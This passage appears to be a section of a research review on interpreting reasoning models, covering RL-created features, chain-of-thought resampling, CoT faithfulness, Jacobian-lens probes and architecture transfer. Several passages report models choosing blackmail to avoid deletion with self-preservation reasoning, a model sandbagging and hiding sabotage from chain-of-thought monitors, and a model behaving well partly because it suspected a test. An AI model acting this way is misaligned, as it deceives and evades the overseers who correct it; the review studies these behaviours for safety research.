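*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the clearest claim that reinforcement learning creates features. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition maths for 58 steps. They then fitted an SAE variant to layer 16 of the final model and applied it to 29 checkpoints from the same run. The variant is designed to find features that stay active over several neighbouring tokens.

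They gave each feature a score for how closely it was tied to reasoning:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^-}.$$

Here $\mu_i^+$ is the feature's average activity on a fixed list of words typical of reasoning, and $\mu_i^-$ is its average on all other tokens. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the feature responds to many kinds of reasoning word and close to 0 if it responds to only one, and $\alpha$ controls how much $H_i$ affects the score. The scores of thirteen features started near zero and rose steadily. One of these features responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to instructions that break a problem into parts, such as "Identify the condition", and a third to "we can write" just before a new equation. The researchers conclude that training built these behaviours from scratch.

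That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A feature can be active and still score near zero. If it accounts for 0.2% of all activity on reasoning words and 0.2% on other tokens, and $H_i$ is 1, its score is exactly zero. A rising score could therefore mean that an existing feature became more specific to reasoning. The researchers state that none of the 13 was appreciably active at first, but their curves show the score, not the activity. The earliest checkpoint also comes after two updates, so they infer, rather than observe, that the features were absent from the base model. As far as timing is concerned, that inference is fairly safe, because two updates change little.

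It is also hard to believe that a model built for mathematics had no way to represent "we can write" or "the final answer is". These features resemble those that Du and colleagues found were strengthened, which also concern how an answer is laid out. The two studies largely agree about what increases during short training on maths, but differ over whether it was already present before training.

Even if some of the features are new, they may not improve the model's reasoning. The researchers sorted their training problems by whether the base model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts, then trained a separate model on each group. For each model, the table shows how many features emerged in it but not in the others, and its average score on five maths benchmarks. The base model scored 30.9.

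| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all attempts correct) | 5 | 33.6 |
| Medium (some correct) | 4 | 38.1 |
| Hard (none correct) | 35 | 31.9 |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most new features but the smallest improvement. Some of the features it strengthened respond to letters that label points in geometry or to subscript formatting. It also weakened many features linked to reasoning. The number of new features therefore gives some idea of how much a model has changed, but not of how much better it reasons.

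### Old concepts in a new arrangement

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, reach a third conclusion, that training changes which concepts dominate without adding or removing any. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could compute the best move in each. After training with GRPO, the models chose a best move in 27–76% of positions, compared with 0.4–8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format. Formatting therefore can't account for most of this gain, unlike the gain that Du and colleagues reproduced by steering.

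The researchers tested whether the models represented properties of the board, and how prominently. To measure prominence, they reconstructed the activations with SAEs, mapped the results in two dimensions, and measured how cleanly each property separated the boards along the map's main axis. As a check, they trained classifiers to read the same properties directly from the original activations. The table gives results from the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A classifier score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For symmetry, the score measures whether boards that are rotations or reflections of each other have similar activations.

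| Property | Prominence before | Prominence after | Classifier score before | Classifier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The stage of the game became much more prominent and whose turn it is became much less prominent, although classifiers could read both perfectly throughout. Information about strategy, such as whether a player must block, could have become clearer but didn't. The classifier results are better evidence than the map, because maps of this kind can distort distances.

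The rearrangement does not explain why the models play better, though. When the researchers steered the trained model along its middle-layer direction for whose turn it is, its move didn't change. They also patched activations between 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Inserting one board's activation at layer 25 of 28 while the model processed the other board made it choose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with an activation from an unrelated board. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. The model seems to determine its move in the late layers, while the most striking changes in its representations occur in the middle layers.

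The classifiers tested for only a few properties, and only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the classifiers would miss features that appear only while the model is writing. Since the models improved so much while none of the tested properties became easier to read, training must have changed something outside these tests, perhaps by adding a new feature or making better use of old ones.

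### Why the choice of dictionary matters

Some of the disagreement could come from the SAEs. With an SAE, researchers can find only the features in its dictionary, so their choice of the checkpoint they fit it to can bias the results towards one answer.

Suppose that after training, an activation is

$$h = 2w_1 + n,$$

where $w_1$ is a feature of the base model and $n$ is a new direction of length one. An SAE fitted to the base model has no entry for $n$. If $n$ is at right angles to everything in the dictionary, the SAE reconstructs $2w_1$ and leaves $n$ in its error. A researcher who looks only at the features will see no change. If $n$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $w_1$, the SAE may report a strength of about 2.6 for $w_1$, and training will seem to have strengthened an old feature. Both mistakes favour reuse.

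Fitting the SAE to the final model creates the opposite problem. If training has rotated an old feature, the SAE's dictionary contains only the new direction. The base model's version of the feature will match that direction less well and may fall below the SAE's activation threshold. If it does, the feature will seem to have emerged during training.

| Study | What the researchers fitted the SAE to | Likely error |
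|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Base model and all later checkpoints together, at the last token of the prompt | Missing features that appear only in written reasoning |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Final model after training | Making altered features look new |
| Nagar and Tan | Activations on general web text | Missing features specific to the task |

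None of the three clearly relied on an SAE fitted only to the base model. Du and colleagues combined the checkpoints to avoid that problem, so it isn't a reason to dismiss their finding of reuse. But their SAE left just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. They also designed an artificial test of whether their method would detect features known to be new, but they report no results from it.

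Nagar and Tan do not specify a checkpoint when they describe how they trained their SAEs. This matters less for their main conclusion, because the classifiers that used no SAE gave the same result.

A crosscoder fitted to the base model and the trained model together would be a fairer test, especially on text that the models write while reasoning. As a control, researchers could give another copy of the base model a similar amount of ordinary next-token training and count how many unshared features result. They could also train a classifier to detect each apparently new feature from the base model's activations. If it succeeds, the information was already there, even if the SAE had no feature for it.

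### The same score by another route

Steering and training can also produce the same score in different ways. Du and colleagues give an example using a much simpler method, putting a few solved problems in the base model's prompt.

| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base with solved examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |

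The examples recovered 97% of the gain on the easier problems but only 36% on the harder ones. The prompted model relies on attention to the examples, while the trained model works without them, so at least part of the mechanism must be different. There is some overlap between the features that changed with the examples and those that changed during training. High recovery on one benchmark is good evidence that the base model had the ability, but weak evidence about how training brings it out.

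Testing whether the mechanism is the same requires experiments on the trained model. If that model relies on the features used for steering, removing them should remove most of the gain. Researchers could also patch the same components in the base and trained models, on the same text, and compare the effects. If the effects match but the trained model activates the components at different times, that would be much stronger evidence of reuse than a matching score.

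### From short maths runs to long agentic training

The three feature studies used dense models, and their main results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also saw formatting features strengthen in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive. Cai and colleagues' weight comparisons extend to models with 32 billion. The tasks were mostly maths problems or single moves in a board game, whose answers a program could check immediately. Developers now also train models as agents, which may take many actions with software tools before there is a result to check.

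Training length matters as well as model size. In Du and colleagues' main run, about 86% of the total increase in feature activity happened in the first 50 steps, and most of it concerned formatting. When they trained for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%. Short experiments therefore mostly capture a model learning to format its answers, and they may underestimate later changes. Du and colleagues cite behavioural studies with conflicting findings on longer training. Some find that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, while one finds that prolonged training lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

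Both can be true of a long task. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts, so a test with 64 attempts would almost certainly record no successes. If training on shorter tasks raised the success rate to 95% per step, the model would complete the task 36% of the time. The trained model could then do a task that the base model almost never completed, even though the base model was already capable of every step. The trained model might also need new features to keep track of a plan over all 20 steps, which short maths problems do not test.

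Developers also often combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the two methods by sampling 256 solutions to each problem in the AIME 2024 maths competition and grouping those with similar wording. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

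| Model | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After both | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed incorrect solutions, while fine-tuning added correct ones. The four models come from several developers and had different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar reasoning. Still, the pattern fits Cai and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes a model's weights much more than reinforcement learning does. Even if reinforcement learning alone mostly reuses features, a frontier model trained with both methods may have acquired new ones during fine-tuning.

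The evidence here covers features, weights and written answers. It does not show whether a circuit traced in a base model still works the same way after reasoning training, which is the most important gap for someone who wants to apply older findings to a reasoning model. Retrieval heads largely survived the training that turned base models into chat assistants, which is a reason to expect that many attention heads will keep their roles. However, the arithmetic features that Du and colleagues studied were still there after reasoning training but stayed active for longer. An engineer who monitors them with a threshold set on the base model could get many more alarms, or different ones, even though the features have kept their meaning.

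## Explaining answers that depend on a long sampled chain of thought

An engineer could understand every circuit in a reasoning model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Circuit tracing and activation patching usually explain a single forward pass, one run through the model's layers that produces probabilities for the next token. A reasoning model samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again, often thousands of times before it answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying even one complete chain of thought is not enough, because the model could have written many others from the same prompt.

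### Why one forward pass is not enough

In slides for a 2026 conference talk on that paper, Macar and colleagues list five difficulties: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability and the unit of analysis.

Serial depth is the number of steps a model carries out in sequence. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote an average of 4,208 tokens per answer to hard maths problems. The model has 48 layers, so an average answer took about 202,000 layers in sequence. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so it can return to the first layer only through a token the model has written. A circuit can explain how the model adds two numbers in one pass, but not why it is adding them if it chose that plan 2,000 tokens earlier. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*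 (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models also seem to use about as many of their layers as base models do. If so, their extra serial depth comes mainly from the tokens they write.

The model samples each token at random from the probabilities it computes. Suppose it gives "so" a probability of 60% and "wait" 40%, and then draws "wait". A complete account of the forward pass would explain the two percentages but not the draw. Recording every draw would make it possible to replay the whole chain, but not to tell whether "so" would have led to the same answer.

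Activations vary continuously but tokens are discrete, so a small change to an activation usually leaves the next token unchanged. Occasionally it changes the token, for example from "so" to "wait", and everything after that may differ. A swap between two experts in a mixture-of-experts layer causes a similarly abrupt change, but a changed token also becomes part of the input to every later forward pass.

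Sampling also makes the process non-differentiable, so researchers cannot simply use derivatives to estimate the effects of patches. For a given random draw, the chosen token stays the same as a patch grows, until it switches abruptly to another token. Researchers can hold the written text fixed and differentiate the probabilities of its tokens, but that ignores the other texts the model might have written. They can also estimate how a patch would change the average outcome, using the approach reinforcement learning uses, but this requires sampling many answers.

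The last difficulty is deciding what to count as a part, because a chain of thought has no built-in components like the heads and layers of a model's architecture. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences, because a single token rarely expresses a whole reasoning step and a paragraph often mixes several. Sentences then play the role that intermediate activations play in a single forward pass.

### Resampling from a sentence

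To find out how much a sentence matters, researchers let the model continue many times with and without it:

1. Split the chain into sentences and choose one, $S_i$.
2. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, let the model finish 100 times, and count the final answers.
3. Keep only the text before $S_i$ and let the model finish another 100 times. Each run now has a new sentence, $T_i$, in place of $S_i$.
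4. Discard the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A separate model judges this by turning sentences into vectors and comparing them.
5. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

If $p$ is the distribution with the sentence and $q$ the distribution without it, Bogdan and colleagues measure the sentence's importance as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

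which is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a question asks for the radius of a circle. The model has worked out that the circle is 10 cm across, and then writes "Wait, they want the radius." Answer A is 5 cm and answer B is 10 cm. With the sentence in place, 85 of 100 continuations end in A. Without it, 49 do. But in 20 of those runs the model made the same point in other words, and 17 of the 20 ended in A. Discarding them leaves 80 runs, of which 32 ended in A. The sentence therefore raises the chance of A from 40% to 85%, and its importance is

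$$0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.85} + 0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.15} \approx 0.53.$$

Without step 4, the measured rise would have been 36 percentage points instead of 45. The sampling error with this many runs is about 13 points either way, so detecting a small effect would require far more runs.

The result measures the sentence's total effect, including the effect of later sentences that it makes more likely. It does not explain why the model wrote the sentence. The method also takes a lot of compute. Testing every sentence in a typical 144-sentence chain from *Thought Anchors* would use around 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to analyzing a chain afterward than to monitoring a model while it works.

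### Plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to ten maths problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect chain for each. They compared it with an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations changed the answer most in the older test, but when they resampled, the most important sentences were those that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reversed an earlier step. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will probably do the calculations that follow from that plan anyway.

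One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, but sentence 13, in which the model set out to convert the number to decimal, raised it sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately misses this rise, presumably because the model has not yet done the conversion.

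A study cited in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reflection mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it. That seems to conflict with what Bogdan and colleagues found, but both findings can be right, because Bogdan and colleagues looked where reflection was most likely to matter. They chose problems with uncertain outcomes and ignored everything the model wrote after it had settled on an answer.

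They also used the model's internals to look for important sentences. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, attend mainly to a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or express doubt. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. In another test, they stopped all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Results from both approaches correlated with resampling at only about 0.2. The researchers find this encouraging, because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different things. But the correlation is too low for attention to replace resampling as a way to save compute.

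### Stated reasons that barely affect the decision

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does. In their scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

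Models often repeat an idea after someone removes it. The researchers therefore measured each idea's resilience, which is the number of times they had to resample before the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. They then measured the idea's importance using only the runs in which it never returned.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001–0.003. If blackmail and its alternative were about equally likely, that would change the probability of blackmail by two to four percentage points. Writing these sentences therefore hardly affected the models' decisions, though the researchers caution that a model could still represent such a motive internally.

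Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, but partly because of how the effects were measured. A model can hardly blackmail someone by email without planning to, so keeping only the runs without a plan also removes most of the runs that end in blackmail.

The same paper casts doubt on a common way of testing chains of thought, inserting a sentence from another source. When the researchers inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern, handwritten sentences and those from other chains had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail chains, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. But the model changed its immediate plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%),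 so much of the difference must arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan.

### Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) examined why a model might ignore an edit to its chain of thought. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, and standardised 256 of its chains. To solve 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one digit, such as by turning "511 + 30 =" into "611 + 30 =". A model that relies on the written numbers should continue with 641, while one that gets the sum from elsewhere should still write 541.

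Across the steps Kang and colleagues tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the total, it copied the altered number in about half the cases. They conclude that in the other half the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain, but it could also have worked out the total again from the question and the earlier steps, which were still in the text.

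They then let the model continue freely after an altered step. They labelled 60 of the results by hand and had a language model label all 3,072.

| What the model did next | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to the answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
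| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The cases in the last two rows, over a fifth of the total by either count, are justifications of an answer that the model reached in some other way. Corrections are ambiguous because the model may have checked the sum, or it may have changed the step because it conflicted with an answer the model already had.

The most informative experiment concerned the second addition. After an ordinary edit, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. That rose to 73.3% when the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on other, unedited problems, but was 14.7% with patterns recorded on edited problems. The model apparently relies on the written number in normal use, but moves its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. Because the edit changes how the model works, someone who only edited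 the text would wrongly conclude that the step hardly matters.

Most other steps showed this less clearly, and three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may not need to write anything. On a harder problem, the model would have fewer ways to work around an altered step. Resampling avoids editing the text because it uses only sentences that the model would write itself. But if the model always writes 541 at that point, resampling produces no alternative to compare, and researchers have to edit the text.

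### A readable record, with omissions

A chain of thought also lets researchers read some intermediate results directly, which they couldn't do with earlier models. In the base-16 problem, the model converted the number to 419,430 and wrote this down. Without a written chain, that value would exist only in the activations, and researchers would need a trained classifier or an SAE to find it. They have reason to expect the chain to contain real intermediate results, because a calculation with too many serial steps for one pass has to go through written tokens.

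The chain of thought can still leave out what influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

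The more of the chain the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many steps, each plausible enough for the model to continue from. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests they rechecked their reasoning less. The written steps affected the answer, so they were not invented afterwards, but no single sentence contained a lie that a monitor could find.

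A test on hiring decisions had a similar result. Qwen3-8B judged the same résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Its reasoning might say that a candidate was overqualified, which sounds reasonable in any one chain, so a person reading only that chain would probably miss the bias. Comparing hundreds of chains revealed it. The sentences that the model wrote more often for Black women than for white men also tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

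Newer models may leave more out of their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in its system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

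These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide its intentions, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the previous model. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be due to reasoning that Astra no longer writes down. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

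A change in architecture could further weaken the chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This lets the model carry out more steps without writing them down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique.

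### What activations still add

Activation methods can look for what the text leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works like the logit lens described earlier, but first multiplies the activation $h_\ell$ by a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer:

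$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$. $W_U$ is the model's final matrix. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers keep the text fixed while computing the derivatives, so they don't have to differentiate through random sampling.

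The researchers studied Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model.

In one example, researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in Sonnet and Opus. The lens can find intermediate results that the model uses but does not write.

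Writing intermediate steps down seems to make the model's internal copies of them less necessary. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the view that written steps contribute to the answer, even though the Brown study found that models can sometimes bypass them.

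In a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional", before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed directions related to the scenario being artificial, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (30 for each of six prompts), compared with none before. Its suspicion had been one reason for its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs.

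In this experiment, researchers intervened on activations, as they do with ordinary models, but measured the effect by comparing many sampled answers. They therefore did not need to trace any whole chain of thought. The same approach could test whether "survival" matters in Sonnet. Macar and colleagues found that written statements about self-preservation had little effect in other models, but an unwritten representation might have more.

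The J-lens also has gaps. It finds only concepts that a single token can express, and the directions it uses account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Some computations do not use these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Sonnet processed questions about a Spanish passage, it said the language was French but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might not use these directions either, and neither the lens nor the written reasoning would then reveal it.

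## Whether each shift restarts the clock

Some people argue that every new way of building models forces interpretability researchers to start over. The table compares the cases. *Carried over* means researchers could use what they already had, *adapted* means they had to change it first, and *failed* means it was wrong or useless for the new models. *Untested* means nobody appears to have checked. Trained tools have to be refitted to every new model, so in that column *adapted* means the usual recipe worked again, perhaps with different training data.

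| Shift | General hypotheses | Methods | Trained tools | Particular findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks to language transformers | Adapted | Adapted | Failed | Failed |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts models | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | Untested |
| Images added through a separate encoder | Carried over | Carried over | Adapted | Carried over for the question and answer, failed for reading the picture |
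| Joint training on text and images | Untested | Carried over | Untested | Failed |
| Short to long inputs | Untested | Adapted | Untested | Carried over |
| Attention to recurrent layers | Carried over | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Carried over | Carried over | Untested | Untested |
| One forward pass to a long chain of thought | Untested | Adapted | Untested | Untested |

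The table's one-word entries leave out exceptions. Retrieval heads carried over to long inputs, but a fixed list of them accounts for less of the retrieval than researchers first thought. The failure under joint training concerns only how information moves out of the image in two models.

Methods carried over best across these changes. Activation patching requires researchers to be able to record and replace a network's intermediate values, which they can do in every model in the table. To adapt it, they mostly had to work out what else a patch disturbs, such as the choice of experts, or where to apply it, such as the recurrent state.

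General hypotheses also survived, partly because they are vague. The hypothesis that different networks learn similar algorithms, for example, is compatible with Mamba doing induction in one layer and a transformer doing it in two. Such a vague claim is hard to refute, but an engineer can learn little from it about a particular new model.

Specific findings carried over best when the new model started from the old one's weights. Extending a model's context left most of its retrieval heads in place, whereas findings about InceptionV1's curve detectors did not carry over to language models, which had no curves to detect. The architecture's name is therefore a poor guide to how much will carry over. A team that continues training a familiar model can expect to keep more of its findings than a team that trains a similar model from scratch.

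Ten of the 32 cells are untested, and seven of those concern trained tools or particular findings. One reason is that researchers tend to fit new tools to a new model instead of checking the old ones. Du and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well an existing SAE would have worked. *Line of Sight* describes SAEs trained from the start on paired images and text for a vision-language model. The training data needed a balance of image and text tokens, because the features an SAE learns depend heavily on that data.

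### The restart argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What researchers know about models' internals is tied to a particular way of building them.
2. Developers adopt new ways of building models before that knowledge matures.
3. So the newest models are always poorly understood.

The fullest version of the argument concerns a model's "substrate", meaning everything needed to run an algorithm in practice, from the network's architecture down to the hardware. Using interpretability to make AI safe then requires assuming that the structures researchers study will stay stable enough for their techniques to remain relevant, and that those structures are a reliable basis for claims about safety.

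In computing, knowledge gained on one substrate can be of little use on another. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any program. But knowing in detail how a complex program worked there would be little help in debugging the same program on an ordinary computer. Nor is understanding how a classical computer factorises numbers enough to design the quantum algorithm for it. People can translate insights between substrates, but this takes skilled work and sometimes a whole academic field.

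Some possible changes are more drastic than any in the table. Developers can give a model external memory and tools, so that part of a plan researchers could once detect in its activations is stored in a file instead. AI systems might design architectures that no human has tried to make understandable, or modify themselves while in use. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a chip that distinguished two tones. Some parts of the chip were essential even though no wire connected them to the path from input to output. The design relied on electromagnetic effects that a human engineer would have tried to exclude.

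These analogies suggest a much greater loss than the table does. A quantum algorithm has very little in common with a classical one, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has the same kind of attention layers and residual stream as a dense model. But humans designed every shift in the table, mostly by changing one part of a familiar model, so the table is weak evidence about architectures that AI systems might invent. Chains of thought already resemble external memory on a small scale, because part of the computation passes through written text.

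A separate criticism strengthens the restart argument. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay that deliberately states its claims strongly, argues that interpretability is a poor guide to future systems because it explains phenomena only after someone has found them another way. Researchers noticed grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, before they looked inside the networks for the cause. The sudden improvement in copying that accompanies induction heads also shows up in ordinary measurements of performance during training. If this pattern holds generally, researchers can start to understand a new design only after developers have moved on to it.

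The cases only partly support this. Work on transformers gave researchers good reason to look for an induction mechanism in Mamba and for retrieval in a hybrid's attention layers, but it did not lead them to expect Mamba's one-token delay or the Address block, which Zeng and colleagues say has no direct counterpart in earlier accounts of retrieval.

### Do methods outlive architectures?

Many methods do not depend on the architecture, and others have close analogues in other architectures. ROME, for example, changes a fact stored in a transformer by making a small edit to one MLP matrix. The published procedure is specific to transformers, but its two main parts are not. The first, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that locates where the model retrieves the fact. The second, a rank-one edit, changes a matrix's output for one chosen input direction and can be applied to matrices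 in many kinds of network.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and methods of reading intermediate layers to recurrent or vision-language models, with varying success. Adapting these methods takes work even when a model's mathematics is close to a transformer's. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf showed that Mamba's updates amount to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter transformer tools to use that equivalence.

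Diffusion language models would be a harder test of the reply. They fill in many positions at once and revise them over several rounds, instead of predicting one token after another. Researchers usually measure a patch's effect on the next token's logit, but these models have no single next token. Researchers could still patch the activations, but they would first have to decide which output to measure and in which round. Barez and colleagues say mechanistic understanding of these models is still lacking.

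The reply therefore answers only part of the restart argument. An engineer who wants to know whether a new model is hiding something needs findings about that model, and a method that transfers only makes them quicker to obtain. If patching took five years to develop and a new circuit takes six months to trace with it, keeping the method saves those five years even if every old circuit is useless.

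In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to broader doubts about the field by noting that people dismissed neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning before each became central to AI. This is a reason to be cautious about dismissing interpretability, but it is weak evidence that interpretability will succeed, because the examples leave out dismissed fields that never recovered.

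His more relevant point is that understanding one architecture can help developers build the next. According to Potts, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. Studies of how transformers represent position also contributed to the schemes that made very long inputs possible. Developers learned something about what a new design would need from the mechanism in the old one, which partly answers the claim that interpretability only explains things afterwards.

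But if research on internals helps developers invent new designs, it may also bring the next shift sooner. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* likewise warns that successful interpretability could advance AI capabilities. Potts concedes that he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic analysis helped to fix it.

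### Results also change between ordinary transformers

A result can fail to transfer between two models of the same kind, or even between two sets of inputs to one model. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector fitted to one dataset often works less well on a related task. Attributing a failure to a paradigm shift therefore requires knowing how often similar failures happen without one.

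*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods of training model organisms, which are models given a particular quirk to test whether interpretability tools can find it. The researchers used two small dense transformers, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

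They then ranked the training methods by how easily tools could uncover the quirk. The tools included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar for the preference for Italian food but differed substantially for the false facts about cakes, even though neither model has experts or recurrent layers and neither had to process images.

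The study shows that a tool's success on one base model can be a poor guide to its success on another. It does not show that the best tool for OLMo is the wrong one for Gemma, because it ranks ways of instilling a quirk, not interpretability tools. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance in training was not the main cause. However, the researchers repeated that test only for the cake quirk, which the tools had trouble finding in any case.

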